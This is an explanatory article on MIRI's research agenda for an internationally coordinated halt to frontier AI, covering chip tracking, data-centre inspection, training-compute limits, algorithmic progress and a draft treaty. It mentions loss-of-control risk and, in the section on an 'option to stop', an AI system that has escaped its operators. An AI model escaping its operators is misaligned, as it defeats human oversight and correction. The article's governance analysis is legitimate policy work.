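# MIRI's research agenda for making a halt to frontier AI possible

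## What the paper argues and why MIRI wrote it

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* is a short research paper that Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis published in July 2025. All three belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The team studies how governments could limit AI development, check that the limits hold and enforce them. The paper argues that if governments jointly decide to stop dangerous AI work, they will need ways to find AI chips, oversee data centres and keep powerful models from spreading. Some of the tools for this do not yet exist, so someone has to build them before governments make that decision. Without significant effort now, the paper concludes, halting will be difficult later "even if there is will to do so".

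MIRI uses "halt" to mean an internationally coordinated stop to the advance of AI capabilities. It wants the halt to be designed to preserve the benefits of AI and to allow a restart once safety is assured, and it expects that many uses of narrow AI systems could continue. The same tools would also make it possible to restrict only one dangerous activity.

The authors presented *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference held in Vancouver. On the team's page for the paper, they call its contents preliminary and "relatively nascent", a starting point for later work. That description is fair, because the paper gives most of the tools only a sentence or two each and is closer to an annotated inventory than to a design.

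### Four risks

Barnett and colleagues start from the expectation that AI systems will come to outperform human experts by a wide margin across many cognitive domains. The change could be fast if AI systems learn to do AI research themselves, since each generation would then speed up work on the next. They want a halt to address four dangers:

- Loss of control: AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended could disempower humanity, possibly to the point of extinction.
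- Misuse: malicious people could use powerful AI to design new biological weapons or to attack critical infrastructure through computer networks.
- Instability and war: an arms race, or the prospect that one state's AI will give it dominance, could set off a conflict.
- Concentration of power: a small group could use AI for surveillance and control on a scale that makes an authoritarian government permanent.

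The last of these is in tension with a halt, which itself requires governments to watch and restrict a great deal. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures amount to a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development". They argue that regulating dangerous AI after companies have built and released it would take far more invasive measures, and might not work at all, so targeted oversight now could mean less intrusion overall. This argument is weaker for someone who doubts that dangerous AI is coming, because they don't expect the later intrusion that oversight now is meant to avoid.

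### Compute, and why the plan runs through chips

Developers first train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of data through a program that adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well. They then refine it in post-training, for example to make it follow instructions or reason through longer problems. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer one question or to have thousands of copies do research for months.

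Every stage uses compute, or computing power, most of which comes from specialised chips. A training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Analysts often express a stock of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia.

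On the current path of AI development, Barnett and colleagues regard compute as the main point at which governments can intervene, largely because it depends on physical hardware. Recent progress has relied on increasing amounts of computing power, and the most advanced chips come from a few dozen factories, which are expensive, large and fragile. Training a leading model takes many thousands of those chips. Inspectors can count chips and visit a data centre. Weights and algorithms are information, and once they have leaked to malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard. Such leaks, whether of models or of the know-how to make them, are called proliferation.

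The qualifier "on the current path" matters because better algorithms, the other large source of progress, let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. If algorithms keep improving, a chip limit that is strict today becomes loose in a few years, and small unmonitored stocks of chips start to matter. The authors accept that controlling compute, a large part of their plan, may not be enough. They say authorities may also have to restrict research on algorithms, depending on how far AI has advanced by then.

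### Thirty-five tools and their grades

The body of the paper lists 35 interventions, the authors' word for single tools or measures, in six groups. It grades the technological readiness of each as high, medium or low. High means that there are no technological hurdles. Medium means that real-world use would take significant effort. Low means that there isn't even a working prototype and important aspects are still undefined.

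| Group | Examples | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip manufacturing | watching for new fabs, controlling equipment | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Compute monitoring | thresholds for training runs, limits on how chips are used | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Non-compute monitoring | outside testing of models, whistleblower channels | 4 | 2 | 1 |
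| Limiting proliferation | securing weights, limiting open release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | tracking key researchers, banning some lines of work | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 12 | 8 |

A high grade reflects only whether the technology is ready, not whether a measure is lawful, affordable or acceptable to anyone. Espionage, tracking the whereabouts of key researchers and verifiably shutting down a chip factory all get high grades. Governments could start the 15 interventions with that grade without inventing anything, but that is a long way from having them in place.

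The eight low grades are the strongest support for the claim about missing tools. Three concern hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip that report its location or limit its use. These grades are for locating chips with these mechanisms, monitoring chip use with them, and verifying that new chips contain them as specified. The other five are for software that monitors AI workloads, controls on consumer computers, AI systems that would audit AI developers automatically, models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

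Barnett and colleagues then ask what each intervention is useful for. They distinguish three capacities that authorities might need: restricting training, inference and post-training. Which one matters depends on the circumstances. If a dangerous model already exists, rules on training can't prevent it, and governance has to focus on who runs the model and for what purpose.

They also rate each intervention against five plans for governing AI. An intervention is "required" if the plan cannot do without it, and "helpful" if it serves some function of the plan but is not essential. It is "maybe required" if several tools could do the same job, or if the need depends on how advanced AI has become when the halt begins. The three people who made these judgements call them preliminary best estimates. For plans by other people, they worked out what functions the plan has to perform, looked for explicit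 mentions of interventions, and added those they thought the plan relied on implicitly. They note that the original authors do not necessarily endorse the results.

### Five plans

Three of the plans come from outside MIRI. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and three co-authors published in 2024, proposes immediate national measures and an international treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all important cognitive abilities, for two decades. Developers would need licences, with requirements based on how much compute they use, and would have to justify the safety of their systems in advance. The plan would also ban certain capabilities, such as self-improvement.

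Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes preventing superintelligence, as well as AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. It would rely mainly on compute limits enforced through hardware features. It would also use legal liability, which would be heavier for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on threats of sabotage. Its central idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each state would hold back from building destabilising AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Export controls on chips and tight security for weights and algorithms would keep the technology from terrorists and other rogue actors.

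Barnett and colleagues add two plans of their own. The Last-minute Wake-up applies if leaders act only after serious harm, and the Chip Production Moratorium would stop the manufacture of new AI chips worldwide.

The authors find that all five plans need substantial control over compute, whether by tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. Securing models against theft and restricting their open release are also essential to most of the plans. Most rely on some interventions with a low readiness grade.

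Given the agreement on compute, a government that has not chosen between a treaty and deterrence could already start tracking chips, since it would need some such control in either case. The agreement is weaker as evidence that there is no other way, because the authors picked plans that each involve halting dangerous AI to some extent, and two of the five are their own. They did aim for variety, and they say that few other plans for a halt are detailed enough to assess.

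Their call for urgency rests on two arguments, which apply to different tools. Hardware-enabled mechanisms need early work because they are technically immature. Tracking chip shipments is technically easy and receives a high grade, but it gets harder with every delay. Neither argument removes the political difficulty, because tracking chips internationally and inspecting data centres both require agreement between governments even before a halt. Preparing for a halt therefore still takes some political will, though less than halting does.

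### How MIRI came to this work

MIRI was founded in 2000 and spent most of its history working on alignment, the technical problem of making sure that an AI system has the goals its makers intend. It describes itself as the first organisation to work on alignment for superintelligence, and says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". MIRI argues that the leading companies are on course to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment, and that the default result is human extinction.

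The change of direction began in mid-2023 and became public in early 2024. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In a companion post on communications, it said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, the work on the most advanced systems, worldwide. MIRI held that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

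MIRI calls for a worldwide shutdown, so it has to explain how one would work. In May 2025, two months before the workshop paper, Barnett and Scher published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda with about 400 open questions, grouped around four scenarios for how states might respond to advanced AI.

In the scenario they favour, Off Switch and Halt, the world first builds the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI, which they call an Off Switch, and later uses it for a global halt that could last decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and to establish control over AI development everywhere, an idea they trace to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Light-Touch continues the arrangement of 2025, with private companies in the lead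 and little state intervention. Threat of Sabotage closely resembles MAIM. Barnett and Scher rated the danger in each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They reject a national project because it would have to succeed at a long series of hard tasks: keep its lead, avoid war, prevent theft, align the AI and turn a technical advantage into a decisive one, all without anyone seizing power at home. Light-Touch seems unstable to them because governments are unlikely to stay uninvolved once AI affects military power, and companies won't be able to protect their models from theft by foreign states. They also doubt that defensive technology could keep pace with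 widely available AI, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

Sabotage might slow everyone down, but only while each side can see what the other is building and reach it in time. Barnett and Scher suspect that maintaining this much visibility could require so much cooperation between rivals that the arrangement would come to resemble an Off Switch. The two plans need much of the same equipment, which may partly explain why a strategy they call reckless in May appears in July among the plans whose technical needs deserve study.

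The table favours the first scenario partly because of how it was constructed. The ratings follow from general descriptions of the scenarios, and the description of a halt assumes that states have managed to coordinate one. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks, but the risk of a halt that fails halfway has no column of its own. The comparison also depends heavily on their view that loss of control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. If they were more hopeful about alignment, their case against a national project would have to rest mainly on the risks of war and lock-in.

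### An option to stop

Barnett and Scher knew in 2025 that there was too little political will for a halt, so their main demand is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They argue that building an Off Switch commits nobody to using it, and that people can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A government worried about terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities would want much of the same monitoring. The Off Switch would allow both a quick response to an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped its operators, and a moratorium lasting years. They consider the ability to sustain a moratorium indispensable because emergency measures alone would not give the science time to mature. They acknowledge that governments could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, and say that careful design and joint enforcement by many states could reduce that risk.

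The July paper takes up the technical part of this programme and leaves most of the legal and institutional part aside.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, made the same distinction before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that "branding is hard" and that an off switch means being able to impose strict restrictions on the most powerful general systems, if the political will exists, and to verify and enforce agreements about them. It would not mean shutting down all AI development. He also pointed to the team's model international agreement as a first attempt to list the components.

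The argument for having the option to halt AI development is good on its own terms, and a legislator can accept it while rejecting MIRI's forecast. But MIRI does not claim to be neutral about whether to use that option, and a government that wants to keep racing has reason to see the preparation as a first step towards a halt.

MIRI's goal does not appear to have changed since. In autumn 2026 it published a policy statement by Scher, which Bourgon, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of the whole organisation. The statement has broader backing than the 2025 agenda, which expressly gave the views of the Technical Governance Team and not of MIRI overall. MIRI still calls stopping all AI development until someone has solved alignment "the only reasonable response".

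Barnett and Scher expected to answer only a small share of their 400 questions themselves, and the team has since looked for more people. Scher describes an eight-week research fellowship that the team announced for 2026, with a stipend of $1,200 a week. In September 2026, MIRI published reading lists and advice for newcomers to the field.

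## Finding, counting and monitoring AI chips

Eighteen of the paper's 35 interventions concern chips. Barnett and colleagues give seven of them a high readiness grade, six a medium grade and five a low one. Arranged by the stage of a chip's life at which they apply, they look like this:

| Stage | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | watching for new factories; verifiably shutting factories down | controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | verifying features built into new chips |
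| Shipment and location | tracking shipments | gathering chips in declared data centres | location tracking built into chips |
| Data centre | periodic inspections; continuous monitoring | deciding which data centres need monitoring | |
| Use | limits on training compute; controls at the data centre | capability limits; chips that can only do inference | monitoring through chip features; monitoring through software; controls on consumer computers |

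Most of the high grades go to work that people can do with physical access and records. Governments can send inspectors today but can't yet rely on chips to report on themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) had already found that most technical verification methods needed years of research. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote it, remained hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

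### At the factory

AI chips are easiest to count where they are made, because very few companies can make advanced ones. The commentary on the team's November 2025 draft treaty describes the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants support the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

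The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have monitors follow each chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and sale to installation in a declared data centre. Monitors could tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large memories and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The resulting count would be the baseline for every later check. Any factory that monitors could not cover would have to stop making AI chips.

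Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling manufacturing equipment would need the consent of every member of the governing council. A chip lasts only a few years, whereas a country that built its own factories and then left the agreement could keep producing chips for much longer. The supply chain is also not fully concentrated, since China has an emerging one of its own.

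It is much harder to confirm that a new chip contains the monitoring features its designers promised than to count it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that nobody can inspect the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chip design and production are also closely guarded. A rival state would therefore struggle to rule out a hidden function, which helps explain the low grade.

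### Stopping production altogether

The Chip Production Moratorium avoids this difficulty. Barnett and colleagues propose a global pause in making new AI chips, reasoning that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Monitors would only have to establish whether a factory is running, which rival states could each check for themselves from satellite images and electricity use. But they would need access to equipment and data that the owner wants to keep secret to learn what a working chip computes.

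The plan depends on timing because it leaves existing chips in place. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If so, a moratorium starting in mid-2027 would leave ten times as much capacity in place as one starting in mid-2025. They think controls on existing chips and on research would help, but that an early moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without them.

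A few months later, Scher and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the moratorium proposal, instead drafted an agreement that lets chip production continue so that people can keep using safe AI. It keeps a production ban as a fallback in case monitoring fails or smuggling can't be stopped. They also insist on finding existing chips, because they think the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if those become a small share of the total. They acknowledge that letting production continue gives up a safeguard, since if states dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

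### Shipment and location

Once a chip leaves the factory, sales records are the main evidence of where it went. Chipmakers, distributors and companies that assemble servers know whom they sold to. Authorities could collect several years of these records and compare them with what owners declare. Even a secret government project has probably bought chips from one of these companies.

Smuggling is the obvious gap, because sales records lead investigators to the first buyer but may not show where the chips went next. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The draft therefore adds sting operations, monitoring of the black market and the repair trade, and payments for people who hand over chips.

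A chip that reported its own location would close much of this gap. It would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. The chip would sign each answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. An attacker who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place, so the method depends on how well the chip resists tampering. MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 verification report, published in March 2026, points out that current chips were not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker.

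Updating the software on existing chips could add weaker location tracking, but owners could decline the update. The draft treats it as a supplement that might catch private evaders. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and co-authors that robust features would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible within months. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress and thought development would still take the full two to five years. They thought adding the features to chips that authorities had already located might take only one or two years.

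### Which chips and training runs count

The draft agreement sets three limits on training, measured in total FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance, hand over code and data for review, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Post-training of a model that predates the agreement could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, except for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

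These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues want a safety margin because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models trained with the same compute more capable.

The draft also limits how much hardware anyone can keep outside monitored sites, to make illegal runs impractical. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Its owner must register it and keep it in a declared facility. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify.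 Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would own a covered cluster.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and has 80 GB of fast memory. Sixteen of them therefore provide 15,840 TFLOP/s and 1,280 GB. The length of a training run follows from a simple relation:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

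Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. At 50%, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, the cluster performs 7.92 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 10²² operations take 1.26 million seconds, or 14.6 days. The draft's own times are half as long because they are based on 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast.

| Limit | Total FLOP | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
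|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring | 10²² | 14.6 days | 7.3 days |
| Ban on post-training | 10²³ | 146 days | 73 days |
| Ban on training | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 2 years |

The owner of the largest legal unregistered cluster could reach the first limit within a week or two, but would need years to complete a prohibited training run. The same owner could cross the post-training limit in two and a half to five months, so hardware limits alone do little to stop people from modifying the powerful models that are already public.

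### Finding and inspecting data centres

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to register its covered clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, since someone could otherwise report it as scrap and then repair it.

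Inspectors can check the chips they find against the register, and cameras can show whether chips leave between visits. Both methods are established in nuclear verification, where the International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. However, inspections cover only the sites that inspectors know about.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and transmission lines that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At that size satellites and electricity data no longer help, so investigators would have to rely on sales records, interviews and informants. This is why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips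 to searching for secret data centres.

An appendix to the draft sets out a schedule that starts with the biggest clusters. The run times here assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | day 10 |
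| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Authorities would reach clusters of each listed size before, or at about the time, their owners could finish a prohibited run. The timing works less well for sizes in between. A cluster of 5,000 chips, for example, could finish a run in little more than two days but might stay unregistered until day 10. One such run would do limited harm, because developers had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP many times by 2025. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which allows 120 days for all covered clusters, whereas the appendix projects two years for the smallest.

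### Training across many small sites

The 25-gigabit limit in the definition rests on the assumption that training requires fast connections between chips. Chips in a training run must constantly exchange updates, and developers normally link them with connections far faster than home or office internet. If slow connections were enough, someone could spread a large run over many sites, each too small to require registration.

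MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that distributed training was a real weakness in the draft. A member of the team reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to estimate how well such training would work at larger scales. The draft already prohibited it, because chips working together over a network count as one cluster. But authorities who discovered one small site would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a larger cluster.

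In response, the team added the 1,280 GB memory limit to the original limit on computing speed. It now takes fewer chips to reach the threshold if they have more memory than an H100. According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run at the scale of leading models and means the run would need five times as many sites.

A state determined to cheat could probably pay double. The number of sites matters more, because an operation with tens of thousands of them needs technicians to visit each one, and any technician could report it. Both estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates beyond the scale of any published experiment, so they are less certain than the arithmetic behind the FLOP limits. It is safer to say that the change makes cheating more conspicuous than that it closes the loophole, as MIRI describes it.

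### What the chips are doing

A registered chip in a guarded building can still be used to train a forbidden model. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, and the two activities may look alike from outside. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to tell them apart.

In compute accounting, the operator logs everything the chips do. A verifier re-runs a sample of that work to check the log, then calculates whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a banned run. The re-run has to happen on machines that both sides trust with secret data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Classifying work by its power consumption is less intrusive but probably easy for a state to fool.

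They find limits on the connections between chips more promising. During training, chips exchange gradients, the corrections that each round of training makes to a model's weights, which are far larger than the text a chatbot sends to users. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but restrict the group's link to the outside, so that it could answer users but not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access and slightly modified equipment, but not access to the operator's code. Progress in distributed training threatens this method too, because the limit must be lower if training runs can exchange less data.

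Secure enclaves protect a computation from the owner of the machine. Only code that both sides have approved can run inside, and neither side sees the other's data. Some Nvidia chips already offer a version called confidential computing. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could withstand attacks by a leading state.

They were more optimistic about FlexHEG, a design in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip, monitors it and can restrict what it does. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Eight months later, Barnett and colleagues still gave monitoring through chip features their lowest grade.

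Barnett and colleagues give a high grade to data-centre controls, which include switches to disable chips, connection limits and the classification of workloads. The grade seems right for switching chips off but too generous for recognising what they compute, given the doubts Scher and Thiergart had expressed. Under the draft agreement, if verification cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be powered off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. A halt could therefore begin before the better tools exist, but it would prevent more of the ordinary AI use that MIRI says it wants to preserve.

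### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce that cost, which engineers could add to existing data centres. Cankaya, a member of MIRI's team, published the working paper in June and asked specialists to find its mistakes.

The paper argues against trying to build a processor that rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own machines, and both inspect simple optical parts such as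 glass splitters that copy a light signal.

The system works in five steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers.
2. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes but do not reveal it. The verifier receives only these. The operator keeps the data and recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap sends nothing else.
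3. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a sealed room at the data centre.
4. Separate computers belonging to the operator, the verifier and a third party re-run the work and check it against the rules.
5. If the computers agree, a minimal verdict leaves the room. A disagreement, a missing record or a result that nobody can reproduce leads to an investigation.

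Checking a random sample of the records keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record and that the taps capture all the traffic. Guards and sensors must therefore prevent data from leaving by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines.

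*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an April 2026 research note by Cankaya, estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's upfront cost. Cankaya wants the whole monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Taps on internal connections, which carry far more data, would probably need to be introduced gradually. This matters for a halt because monitoring large training runs requires either internal taps or a guarded perimeter around the whole cluster. The cheaper external taps are better suited to monitoring inference.

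Other parts of the design are unfinished. Re-running a computation can produce tiny rounding differences unless the operator records details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Nobody has built the fixed-function device that would strip hidden messages from network traffic. Governments would also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch came from cheating or a fault, since false alarms could end an agreement as easily as ignored violations could.

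Two other papers from 2026 develop parts of the same approach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the taps. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* examines how well a permitted computation predicts the data that leaves the servers. A better prediction leaves less room to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. One of the paper's three options for the checking step is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

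Harack and colleagues reach a similar view of what is possible and when. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect new features inside AI chips to take several years to spread, whereas equipment placed elsewhere in a data centre might need only months of focused work. Scher is one of the Oxford report's 27 authors, so the two groups' agreement is not fully independent.

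The Oxford report thinks the confidential-computing features of current chips could offer a quick route, and wants states to jointly build a neutral data centre for the sensitive checks. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial chipmakers, and prefers to keep the data inside the operator's own building. The Oxford plan needs fewer secure rooms, but states would have to let their most sensitive data leave the site. Cankaya's plan avoids this, but it puts a small group of foreign computers inside every monitored data centre, where even a tiny leak could expose the operator's secrets.

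## Limiting models and research, and stopping an emergency

The training limits in MIRI's draft agreement are fixed, but the compute needed for a given ability falls as algorithms and data improve. This algorithmic progress would weaken the limits year by year, so control over chips could not sustain a long halt by itself.

### How fast a fixed limit weakens

Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, which is the older standard figure. Their estimate used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Scher published in December 2025, gives a much higher estimate of up to 60-fold a year. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training.

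Suppose that a leading model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that an agreement then bans training above 10²⁴. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until someone can train an equally capable model within the limit is:

years = log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log(*r*)

The table also shows the wait until 10²² FLOP is enough, an amount within easy reach of an unregistered cluster.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Until 10²² FLOP is enough |
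|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and co-authors) | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 60-fold (Scher's high figure) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The example assumes that research continues at its old pace during the halt, which the agreement's restrictions on research aim to prevent.

Scher combined training-compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, Scher identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then measured how quickly the minimum compute fell. A weighted average of the results gave a fall of about 60-fold a year, while the median was 16-fold.

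These figures describe catching up with abilities that some model already has. This is easier than reaching new abilities, because later developers know that the goal is possible and can train on the output of stronger models. The figures are therefore directly relevant to proliferation, such as how soon a small group could reproduce a dangerous model. They are much less useful for estimating when a developer under a compute limit could build superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet.

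The 60-fold figure is uncertain even as a measure of catching up. Each trend line is fitted to at most eight models, and the results for single score levels range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the tests, and many use extra compute when they answer, which the method does not count. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

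Other estimates are mostly lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar method and reports 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold and a range of 2 to 50, and suggests that better data may account for most of the gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found 2-fold to 6-fold. At 10-fold, the limit in the example would last two years, so a moratorium meant to last decades would need more than a cap on compute even if Scher's high figure is badly wrong.

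Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would probably allow monitored training runs to use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The team acknowledges that the plan would still depend on two uncertain assumptions. It assumes that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with existing methods and data, and that 10²² FLOP, below which nobody checks, is too little even with illicit new methods.

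### Whether chip limits would also slow research

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models with openly available weights. About half would have been possible under a cap of either eight H100s or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. The Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, came out of experiments on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

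A cluster of eight H100s is half the size at which the draft agreement would require owners to register it. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

This may understate what researchers need. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total compute also grew roughly 2.5-fold each year, and on that trend the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with few chips would probably turn to ideas that take less compute to test.

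*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the view that scale matters. It attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the Transformer. This advantage grew with the size of the experiment. Epoch AI reports that the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Someone with a small hidden cluster might therefore find a good idea without being able to tell how good it is. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the study extrapolates to 10²³, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

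### The seventeen tools that do not involve chips

The other 17 interventions in the July 2025 paper are aimed at models, developers and research. Barnett and colleagues grade their readiness as follows:

| Purpose | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what developers are doing | mandatory reporting of capabilities; outside testing of models; espionage; whistleblower channels | inspections of safety and security practices; auditors inside companies | AI systems that act as auditors |
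| Preventing spread | controlled access for selected users; limits on open release | security for weights; security for algorithms | models tied to particular hardware; models that resist retraining |
| Restricting research | tracking key researchers; rules against AI models speeding up AI research | defining and banning dangerous research; monitoring researchers' work | |

Reporting and outside testing work only for models that a developer admits to having. Auditors inside a company, whom Barnett and colleagues compare to compliance monitors in finance, see more, but only where they have been let in. Governments would have to rely mainly on informants and spies to discover undeclared projects.

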